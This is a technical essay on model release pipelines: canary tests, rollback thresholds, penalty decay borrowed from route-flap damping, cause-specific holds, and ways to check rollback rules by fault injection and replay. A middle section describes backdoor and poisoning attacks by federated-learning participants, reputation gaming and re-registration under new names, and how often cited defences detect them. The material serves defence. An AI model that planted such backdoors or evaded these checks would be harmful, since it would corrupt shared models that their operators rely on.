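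One suggestion for network routing is to suppress an unstable route more aggressively if another route leads to the same place. A team could likewise suspend one of two interchangeable data feeds quickly, but should wait longer before suspending the only feed that reports fraud.

#### Why operators turned damping off

*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) explains that damping severely penalised sites for being well connected. One change at such a site produced many messages over different paths, and routers counted these messages as repeated flaps. Many operators switched damping off, and the router manual page *BGP route flap dampening* still describes the command as "not recommended nowadays".

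The original settings were too strict. In a week of measurements from 2010, a suppression threshold of 2,000 points, then a common default, suppressed 13.16 percent of address blocks. Raising the threshold to 6,000 reduced that share to 1.32 percent and still cut routing messages by 19 percent compared with no damping. This worked because 3 percent of address blocks produced 36 percent of the messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. The routing group of RIPE, a forum of network operators, also recommends at least 6,000.

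The worked example for model updates has a similar flaw. If a sound source releases every day and the pipeline wrongly rolls back 10 percent of its candidates, its penalty averages about 2,000 points in the long run, so it would spend much of its time suspended. A sound source that releases weekly would average only about 290. To correct for this, the team could add 900 points for each rollback and subtract 100 for each release without one, which would balance out at the expected rollback rate of 10 percent. The team shouldn't let the total fall below zero, or a long good record would protect a source that suddenly becomes faulty.

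RIPE notes that any flaps during suppression add to a route's penalty, so an unstable route stays out of use. A release pipeline lacks this information because a suspended source releases nothing, so the source's penalty falls whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. The team can continue to test the source's candidates offline and add points when they fail.

Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which routers calculate penalties without suppressing anything. A team could likewise calculate penalties for a year of past rollbacks to see which sources it would have suspended. They also warn that an attacker can fake flapping to get a victim's addresses suppressed. Similarly, someone who can force rollbacks could get the team that writes security fixes suspended, so rollbacks under investigation for manipulation shouldn't count toward the penalty until the investigation ends.

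### Holds that depend on the cause

A decaying penalty treats all rollbacks alike, but a frozen feed and a poorly trained model need different responses. Sadeghian and colleagues simulate a pipeline with two kinds of hold, both of which normally block retraining.

If corrupted input caused the rollback, nobody can override the hold, because a model trained on corrupted data would be faulty too. The hold ends after 200 consecutive clean cases, or when a long timer expires. If the candidate performed badly on clean inputs, the hold is shorter and allows an emergency override. The system may retrain early if all four of these conditions are true:

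- A minimum time has passed since the rollback.
- The incumbent's accuracy has fallen far below its earlier level.
- Enough true outcomes have arrived to train on.
- The inputs are clean.

Retraining after a rollback requires a much larger fall in accuracy than ordinary retraining does. Otherwise the system could immediately repeat the retraining that just failed.

If the pipeline uses the same cooldown for every cause, a short cooldown may let it retrain on a feed that is still broken, while a long one may prevent it from responding when conditions really change soon after the feed recovers.

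#### A failed test and a later success

Sadeghian and colleagues tested this on a data stream with temporary corruption followed by a real change. They compared their two holds with a single cooldown of 5,000 cases. With either design, none of the 30 runs were still locked when the real change arrived.

The single cooldown avoided the problem by accident. An unrelated rollback about 4,000 cases before the corruption had locked the system, so it was not testing a candidate when the corruption began, and the corruption triggered no rollback. The lock then expired before the real change. The single cooldown kept the system locked for 11 percent of the stream, compared with 6 to 7 percent for the two holds, but the extra locked time did not measurably change the net result.

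The researchers then built a new stream to produce the situation they had intended, with 2,266 corrupted cases, then 500 clean ones, then the real change. This time, the single cooldown was still in force in all 30 runs when the change arrived, while the design with two holds had released its hold 146 cases earlier in every run. Accuracy over the stream was 67.0 percent with the two holds and 62.5 percent with the single cooldown.

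The second result is described as an "existence proof" because the stream was designed after the first result was seen. Moving the real change 200 cases earlier would have left both designs locked. The 30 runs also used the same data and differed only in which cases went to the canary. The experiments therefore show that a cause-specific hold can help, but not how often it would help in practice.

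A team can still use the idea with little effort. For the frozen order feed, it could end the hold once statuses have changed normally for a full day, instead of waiting 25 days for a penalty to decay. This requires a good check that the data is clean. On another stream, with subtler corruption, the researchers' check flagged only 0.5 percent of the corrupted cases. A pipeline would probably treat a rollback caused by such a fault as a quality problem, wait for the shorter hold to end, and then retrain on the same bad feed. A person should therefore inspect the data after two quality rollbacks in a row from one feed.

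### Finding the source responsible

A penalty is only fair if the team knows which source caused the rollback. Many releases, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, combine several changes, often from different teams. If one of eight changes is faulty, a team can find it in three rounds by testing half of them, then repeatedly halving the group that contains the fault. At ten days per canary, this would take the support team a month, and it would fail if the fault came from a combination of changes. Releasing changes separately avoids the search but takes more canaries.

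Researchers have studied attribution most closely in *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), encryption hides the individual updates, so the server can see only the combined one. If the model's average loss (a measure of its errors) rises to more than 1.25 times its last approved value, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part in that round by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies the participants' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Participants with higher reputations are more likely to be selected for later rounds.

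Honest participants therefore lose reputation temporarily if they share a round with an attacker. In a small test on synthetic data, with 11 honest participants and one attacker who sent random noise, the method reached about 80 percent accuracy, while ordinary averaging failed. However, these conditions are very different from those of a commercial service.

The chosen numbers would also let an attacker keep a high reputation by behaving well every other time, because one bad round and one good round multiply a reputation by 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02. More attackers could hurt honest participants. If six of 12 participants were selected at random each round and two of the 12 always attacked, an honest participant would share about 73 percent of its rounds with an attacker. Its reputation would then fall on average, although more slowly than the attackers'.

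A release team could apply a similar shared penalty temporarily. After a rollback with eight possible sources, it could add a few penalty points to each. Once it knows the cause, it could remove the points from the other seven and give the responsible source the full penalty.

#### Sources that change identity

Suspension doesn't work if a source can return under another name. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) discusses this risk for projects that let anyone help train a language model over the internet. A participant may register several times and upload identical updates to earn credit repeatedly for the same work. The system it describes therefore assigns each participant its own data and checks whether the participant's update improves the model more on that data than on a random sample.

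*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using this system to train a 72-billion-parameter model. The system gives a negative score to participants whose updates help more on random data than on their assigned data. It also scales each update relative to the median size, so one participant can't dominate the result with an unusually large update.

These checks can expose copied work, but not a suspended participant who does real work under a new name. Assumpcao and Villas give every newcomer the highest possible reputation, which would give a suspended source a strong reason to take a new name. It would be safer to start newcomers with a small canary and a stricter promotion threshold, even though this delays honest ones. Inside a company, the same problem can arise when someone renames a feed or moves a job to a new account. The team should attach the record to something harder to change, such as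 the origin of the data.

#### Rejecting updates by their measured effect

If the server has access to individual updates, it can test each one and reject those that make the model worse. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) tested one such defence, AutoDFL, with 20 participants, six of whom were malicious. AutoDFL ranked the updates by how much they improved accuracy and reduced loss, and kept the best 13 of 20.

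AutoDFL identified 85 to nearly 100 percent of malicious participants against an attack that damaged the model's general performance. Against *backdoor* attacks, it identified 18 to 98 percent, depending on the attack and the data. A model with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a secret trigger, so a harmful update can score well on ordinary tests. AutoDFL also rejected about 24 to 31 percent of honest participants in the backdoor experiments. Some of these rejections were unavoidable, because a rule that keeps 13 updates when 14 are honest has to reject at least one honest update.

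Bouchiha and Blanc's own method compares the updates with one another and keeps those that agree most closely. In the backdoor experiments, it identified at least 96 percent of malicious participants but rejected 22 to 26 percent of honest ones. If the team counted each rejection as a strike, an honest participant with a 25 percent chance of rejection per round would have a 91 percent chance of three or more strikes in 20 rounds.

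Averaging a source's reputation score over many rounds can smooth out a test's occasional mistakes, but it can't correct a test that regularly misses the fault. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated reputations from the measured detection rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. With their method, honest participants ended at about 0.8 and malicious ones at about 0.1. With AutoDFL, malicious participants ended as high as 0.42 in the worst case.

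The measured effects of updates can also depend on how they are tested. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* reports that applying updates too strongly during the test produced more negative scores and inconsistent rankings. A team that scores sources this way should repeat the test with different settings and check that each source's rank stays roughly the same.

Both approaches can disadvantage a source with unusual but valid data. If only one contributor supplies Portuguese conversations, its updates may differ from all the others and barely improve the average score. *FLARE* (2025) reduces the influence of doubtful participants instead of banning them, and lets reputations decay. It leaves protecting users with rare but valid data to future work. Before suspending the Portuguese contributor, the support team should test its updates on Portuguese chats, where any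 improvement would be visible.

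## Checking that the rules work

In theory, the support model's rule withdraws an equally good candidate about 2 percent of the time and a candidate that is 3 points worse about 98 percent of the time. These figures depend on customers behaving independently, all the records arriving, and the software applying the rule as the team wrote it. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the team may never notice during ordinary work, because a missed rollback raises no alarm and nobody sees how a wrongly withdrawn candidate would have performed. The team therefore has to create some test cases with known right answers and re-examine some of the rule's past decisions.

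### Releasing the incumbent against itself

To count false rollbacks, the team can give the incumbent a new version number and send it through the pipeline as a candidate. Both groups of customers then get the same model, so every rollback is false. Suppose 100 such releases produce seven rollbacks. If the true rate were 2 percent, fewer than one in 200 sets of 100 releases would produce seven or more, so something is wrong. New servers may answer slowly in their first hour, or the software may be counting several chats from one customer as independent.

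The support model's canary takes ten days, so 100 of them in a row would take nearly three years. A faster method uses records from past weeks when the incumbent served everybody. The team splits 12,000 customers at random into two groups, applies the rule, and repeats this a thousand times with different weeks. This takes minutes and tests the metric and the thresholds, but not the servers, the traffic router or the reporting code, so the team still needs a few full releases to test those.

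Self-comparison also measures the combined false-alarm rate of all the guardrails, so the team no longer has to guess how much they overlap.

Testing the rules on an identical copy of the incumbent probably underestimates the rate of false rollbacks. Real candidates differ from the incumbent, and even a harmless difference can trigger a guardrail.

### Injecting known faults

To count misses, the team damages a copy of the incumbent and checks whether the rule withdraws it. The team might freeze the feed of order statuses, restore an outdated prompt or cut off the second half of every answer. If the fault shows up in crashes, response times or the text itself, the damaged copy can run in a shadow deployment, where no customer sees it. If the fault appears only in customers' behaviour, the team can alter old records instead. For example, changing 3.75 percent of one group's resolved chats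 to unresolved lowers its resolution rate from 80 to 77 percent.

Suppose the rule catches all 60 injected faults. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5 percent of the time is

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049.$$

After 60 faults without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults.

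| Faults injected, none missed | Miss rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the invented example of 1,000 releases, 50 of which were harmful, a 5 percent miss rate means 2.5 misses, which cost $95,000 without contamination and $475,000 with it. A perfect score on 60 faults isn't enough to distinguish a 5 percent miss rate from zero. If the rule misses one of the 60, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to 7.7 percent.

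The calculation treats the faults as independent and representative, but sixty variations on a frozen data feed amount to little more than one test. The support model's rule should miss small faults far more often than large ones, so the team should inject faults of several sizes and report a miss rate for each size.

#### Damaged robot skills

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, injected faults into the software of a simulated two-armed robot that was learning to put a peg in a hole. Each run had 13 rounds of training, and each round produced a new version of the software. In three of the rounds, the researchers added random noise to the new version's weights. They repeated this with four random seeds, which gave 12 damaged versions, and compared three ways of handling them.

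One system released every version and left it in place. A second tested the candidate and the incumbent in 30 trials each before release, and promoted the candidate only if its average reward was within 10 percent of the incumbent's. The third released every version, then restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds.

| System | Damaged versions stopped or reversed | Undamaged versions stopped or reversed | Average drop in reward at the fault |
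|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 of 12 | none | 14.5% |
| Gate before release | 12 of 12 | 22.5% | none measurable |
| Rollback after a 15% drop | 9 of 12 | none | 17.6% |

The gate's perfect score was almost certain from the start, because the researchers had chosen the amount of noise so that the damage would exceed the gate's 10 percent limit. The measured losses ran from 16 to 36 percent. The rollback rule caught all three faults in three of the four runs and none in the fourth, where the drops stayed within the 15 percent limit. Because faults in the same run had the same outcome, the 12 faults were closer to four independent trials than to 12.

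Qin and colleagues then varied the amount of noise. Small amounts reduced performance by less than 15 percent and never triggered a rollback. At the original amount, performance fell by about 18 percent on average for two of the four robots, so chance variation could easily keep the measured drop below the limit. None of 12 tests on undamaged versions triggered a rollback, but by the formula above, a false-alarm rate of 22 percent is still possible.

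The gate's rejections of undamaged versions are harder to interpret because ordinary training can also make a robot worse, so some of these rejections may have been correct. The rejection rate also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

If both systems performed this way on the 1,000 invented releases, the gate would wrongly stop about 214 sound candidates, costing $427,500. The rollback rule would miss 12.5 harmful releases, costing $475,000, and the harmful releases it caught would do some harm before being rolled back. These costs are too close and the underlying rates too uncertain to justify choosing one system over the other. A team could use both, since the gate acts before a fault reaches users and the rollback rule acts afterwards.

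#### Counting only one kind of error

The same project included a safety layer that screened the robot's movements. It cut safety-rule violations by 98 to 100 percent on five of six tasks, but did so by discarding the robot's commands on most steps. On the only task the robot could sometimes complete without the safety layer, its success rate fell from 2 percent to zero. A forbidden zone overlapped the area where the arm had to work. The safety layer in the original software also checked one fixed point instead of the arm's actual position. Neither mistake showed up in the results because the test recorded violations but not completed tasks.

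Any test with injected faults should include undamaged copies of the incumbent, because a rollback rule that withdrew every candidate would also catch every fault. Preferably, the people on duty should not know which copies are undamaged. The team should also compare the values that reach the rule with those in the original logs, because a rule that reads the wrong column may show no sign of trouble for months.

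### Replaying past releases

A team that keeps the records from earlier canaries can apply a new rule to them and see which releases the rule would have withdrawn, and how soon. This is the easiest way to compare two thresholds, since the team can test both on the same data.

Replay works only up to the point where the old rule stopped each canary. Suppose the support model's early rule withdrew a candidate after 1,000 customers per version. The team can replay a rule that would have acted after 500, but not one that would have waited for 6,000, because the candidate served only 1,000 customers. A history of quick rollbacks therefore provides little evidence about whether slower ones would have been better.

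The team also has to know which past candidates were harmful. It may know this for promoted candidates, because they went on to serve everyone. For withdrawn candidates, it usually has only the measurements that led to the rollback. If it counts every withdrawn candidate as harmful, the old rule will appear to have made no false rollbacks.

If the team tries 20 thresholds on the same release history and keeps the best, part of that threshold's success is luck. The team can get a fairer estimate by choosing the threshold on the older two-thirds of the releases and testing it on the newest third.

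In a simulation, both models can run on identical events, which removes much of the noise. Alzahrani (2026), in *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, used this method for a simulated investment system in which several AI agents advise on a portfolio. When the candidate and the incumbent ran on different market movements, wrong promotions rose from 3.4 to 6.1 percent of decisions. A support team can't do the same with old chats, because the customers in them can't react to a new model's answers.

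### Retesting withdrawn candidates

A direct way to find false rollbacks among real candidates is to retry some of those that were withdrawn. The team should choose them at random, because engineers will otherwise tend to pick the candidates they think were withdrawn by mistake.

Suppose the team has withdrawn 95 candidates, as in the example of 1,000 releases, and runs new canaries for 20 of them. Eleven pass. The retest makes mistakes of its own, and if it passes 95 percent of sound candidates and 5 percent of harmful ones, the proportion *s* of sound candidates satisfies

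$$0.95s+0.05(1-s)=\frac{11}{20},\qquad s\approx 0.56.$$

This suggests about 53 false rollbacks, or 5.6 percent of the sound releases. But with only 20 retests, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 29 to 80 percent. To get a precise figure, the team needs several years of retests, or many more per year.

The retest should use only new data, unlike the test of a resubmitted candidate. The rule selected these candidates for their bad scores, so counting those scores again would make the rule look right too often.

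A retest exposes some customers to a candidate that may well be harmful. The team can limit the harm by keeping the canary small and stopping early, but it should not retest candidates that leaked private data or gave dangerous advice. It should state that its estimate excludes those candidates.

Promoted candidates need a similar check, since injected faults only cover problems that somebody has thought of. After one promotion in ten, chosen at random, the team could leave 2 percent of customers on the old version for another month. If the new version does worse than the old one over that month, the rule has promoted a harmful candidate. The drawback is that the customers left on the old version wait longer for any improvement.

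### Precision and recall in service

Operators often summarise a rule by its *precision*, the proportion of rollbacks that were right, and its *recall*, the proportion of harmful candidates that it withdrew. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful candidates are. In the example of 1,000 releases, half of all rollbacks were false, so precision was 50 percent. The same rule, tested on equal numbers of sound and harmful candidates, would have a precision of 95 percent. Precision measured in a test full of injected faults is therefore a poor guide to how often an engineer will find a real problem after a rollback.

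Published figures from working services seem to be rare. In 2020 Microsoft engineers described Gandalf, a system that stopped faulty updates to the company's Azure cloud. They reported 92.4 percent precision and 100 percent recall for one group of components, and 94.9 percent precision and 99.8 percent recall for another. The 100 percent recall meant that no bad update had caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could have gone undetected without lowering the figure. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern cloud software, whose failures are usually easier to notice than a drop in the quality of a model's answers.

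#### A simulated trading system

Alzahrani's simulation can count errors that a live service can't, because the simulator can estimate each candidate's true quality. An automatic process proposed changes to the team of agents, such as adding a specialist in market risk. To enter a simulated canary, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by a fixed margin in a replay of 26 weeks, after a deduction for noise.

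Of 2,112 decisions, 3.4 percent promoted a candidate whose true improvement did not exceed the margin, compared with a target of 5 percent. These errors made up 5.9 percent of promotions, and 11.4 percent of the 96 simulated market histories contained at least one. All three figures are correct, so a team has to decide which one to report before it starts counting. Most of these promotions did little harm, since only 0.4 percent of decisions promoted a candidate that was truly worse on the measure the gate used.

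Alzahrani reports a rollback precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.80 across 576 episodes, none of which ran in a real market. Every episode contained an attack or a fault, such as stale data or an agent with corrupted instructions, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary service.

Recall leaves out the harm a fault does before the rollback. In one episode, the system promoted a risk specialist just before market volatility suddenly collapsed, and the simulated portfolio lost 1.2 percent before the rollback. The rule's limit on losses was 8 percent, so one of its other two limits, on extreme losses and on overall performance, presumably triggered the rollback. This counts as a success when calculating recall, although the rollback couldn't recover the money. An audit should therefore record whether the rollback happened and how much harm each fault did before it.

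In another episode, the gate rejected a design that the simulator ranked highly because its score fell 0.002 short of the 0.02 margin.

A test that uses the rule's own metric also can't show that the metric is wrong. When Alzahrani changed the objective to count only investment returns, performance in the canary increasingly diverged from performance after deployment. The support team could guard against this by having staff judge a random sample of chats each month without seeing the resolution rate.

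### Comparing whole policies

A rule can make few errors and still do more harm than good, because a canary delays good candidates as well as bad ones. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their full policy, which can retrain, alert or roll back, with six others on 13 data streams. Eight streams were real records, including electricity prices, weather, flight delays and insect-sensor readings. The researchers made the other five by adding sudden changes, gradual changes or corrupted inputs to real streams.

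The six other policies were:

- never retrain;
- send alerts but never retrain;
- retrain at fixed intervals;
- retrain whenever a detector reports a change, and deploy at once;
- do the same, but with a canary and rollback;
- retrain after a detected change only if the expected benefit exceeds the price.

Policies with a canary ran 30 times on each stream, with different cases going to the candidate each time.

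With the retraining penalty set to 1, so that one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, one of the two policies that retrained freely and deployed immediately had the best average result on every stream except one. The exception was a stream of poker hands with no real change, where several policies tied. Sadeghian and colleagues had expected the full policy never to be meaningfully worse than the others.

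Removing the canary and rollback from the full policy improved the net result on 11 streams, worsened it on one, and didn't change it on the poker stream. On the 11 streams, the improvement was equivalent to avoiding a wrong prediction in roughly 1 to 10 percent of cases. The penalty for retraining hardly affects this comparison, since varying it across its main range, from 0.1 to 5, changed net results by well under 1 percent.

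Adding a canary to the policy that deployed at once gave a similar result, with losses on 11 of the 13 streams and a gain on one. The canary reduced the largest temporary fall in accuracy on only six streams.

#### Where the full policy won

The full policy's wins over three simpler policies, on four of the streams, all came at higher retraining prices.

| Stream | Price range, in wrong predictions per retraining |
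|---|---|
| Electricity, with corrupted inputs followed by a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with an added gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with an added sudden change | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining more freely worked better, and above it, never retraining did. The four streams come from two sets of records, so they are weaker evidence than four separate successes. With a different type of model, the full policy did worse than immediate deployment on the first stream in the table, even at a price of 100, which is within that stream's range.

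The table leaves out the policy that weighed each retraining against its price. It beat the full policy on ten of the 13 streams at prices of 1 and 10, while the full policy beat it on five at a price of 100. A team may therefore gain more from deciding carefully when to retrain than from adding a canary.

#### What these results count against

The results are good evidence that a canary with automatic rollback does not always help. On the forest-cover streams, the policy that added only a canary to immediate deployment made up to 57 rollbacks per run, and many of the withdrawn models would have improved the service. Every false rollback did considerable harm because the old model was losing accuracy.

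These results provide much less evidence about how strict the rollback threshold should be, because switching off the canary removed the waiting time, the promotion test, the rollbacks and the cooldowns together. Sadeghian and colleagues had also planned to compare each new model with the old one on the same 5,000 later cases, which would have shown how many rollbacks were false. They cancelled the comparison because 167 of 5,850 new models appeared too near the end of a stream, and their plan did not cover those cases.

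The streams also leave out contamination costs, one of the main reasons for cautious release. They are fixed recordings, and the true outcome of each case arrives later whatever the model predicted. A bad model can't hide an outcome by blocking an honest payment, change how customers behave, or write text that later models learn from. Some streams contain corrupted inputs, but the served model did not cause the corruption. The only harm from a missed rollback is therefore the wrong predictions made while the bad model is in service. In the invented cost examples, this is closer to the $38,000 miss than to the $190,000 one.

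Even so, rollback did badly on a stream meant to show its value, where the inputs contained subtle corruption that the system's input check almost never detected. After the corruption began, the full policy rolled back a model for poor quality in 22 of 30 runs, but it still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than immediate deployment over the stream's roughly 540,000 cases. The full policy also trained its models on up to 30 percent fewer labelled cases, which probably explains part of the gap.

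### Direct tests of the thresholds

Sadeghian and colleagues also changed the thresholds one at a time. Their default rollback margin is 3 percentage points, and their promotion threshold is a lead of one standard error on the cases that only one of the two models got right.

Suppose the final stage has 600 cases, and in 60 of them (an invented number) one model is right and the other is wrong. The rule promotes the candidate if it wins at least 34 of the 60 and rolls it back if it wins 20 or fewer. If the candidate wins 21 to 33, the incumbent also returns, but without a rollback charge or a cooldown. This range is the rule's hold region, although testing does not continue there.

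The changes were tested on two groups of streams, with ten runs per stream. The table gives the average change in net result, measured in correct predictions. A difference counts as resolved if it exceeds two standard errors.

| Change to the standard rule | Four streams: electricity, weather and two altered streams | Two insect-sensor streams |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion bar lowered to zero | +884, not resolved | 0 |
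| Rollback margin cut from 3 points to 1 | +853, not resolved | +4,548, resolved |
| Rollback margin raised from 3 points to 5 | +30, not resolved | −263, not resolved |

Even with the promotion bar lowered to zero, a candidate still had to do at least as well as the incumbent in the final stage. The change therefore affected only candidates with a very small lead, and promoting or rejecting those should make little difference on average. This may explain why the researchers found no clear effect. Their result doesn't show that a team could safely promote candidates that measure worse than the incumbent.

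The smaller rollback margin, which makes rollback easier, gained about 1 percent of all cases on the insect-sensor streams. This is the experiment's only direct support for easier rollback, and it is modest. The figure averages two streams on which nine of the 21 tested changes had opposite effects. With so many comparisons, one or two could also pass the two-standard-error limit by chance.

Some of the other results look accidental. On the group of four streams, halving the canary's length improved the net result by about 2,200, and doubling it improved the result by about 2,100. Both differences were resolved. It is hard to explain why the standard length did worse than both unless the result depended on which borderline candidates happened to pass.

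The best settings also differed from stream to stream. Ten of the 21 changes helped one group and hurt the other. Sending 10 percent of cases to the candidate instead of 20 percent gained about 12,400 correct predictions on a corrupted stream of flight delays and lost about 2,900 on an altered stream of electricity prices. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore advise readers to repeat the tests on their own data before adopting the paper's settings.
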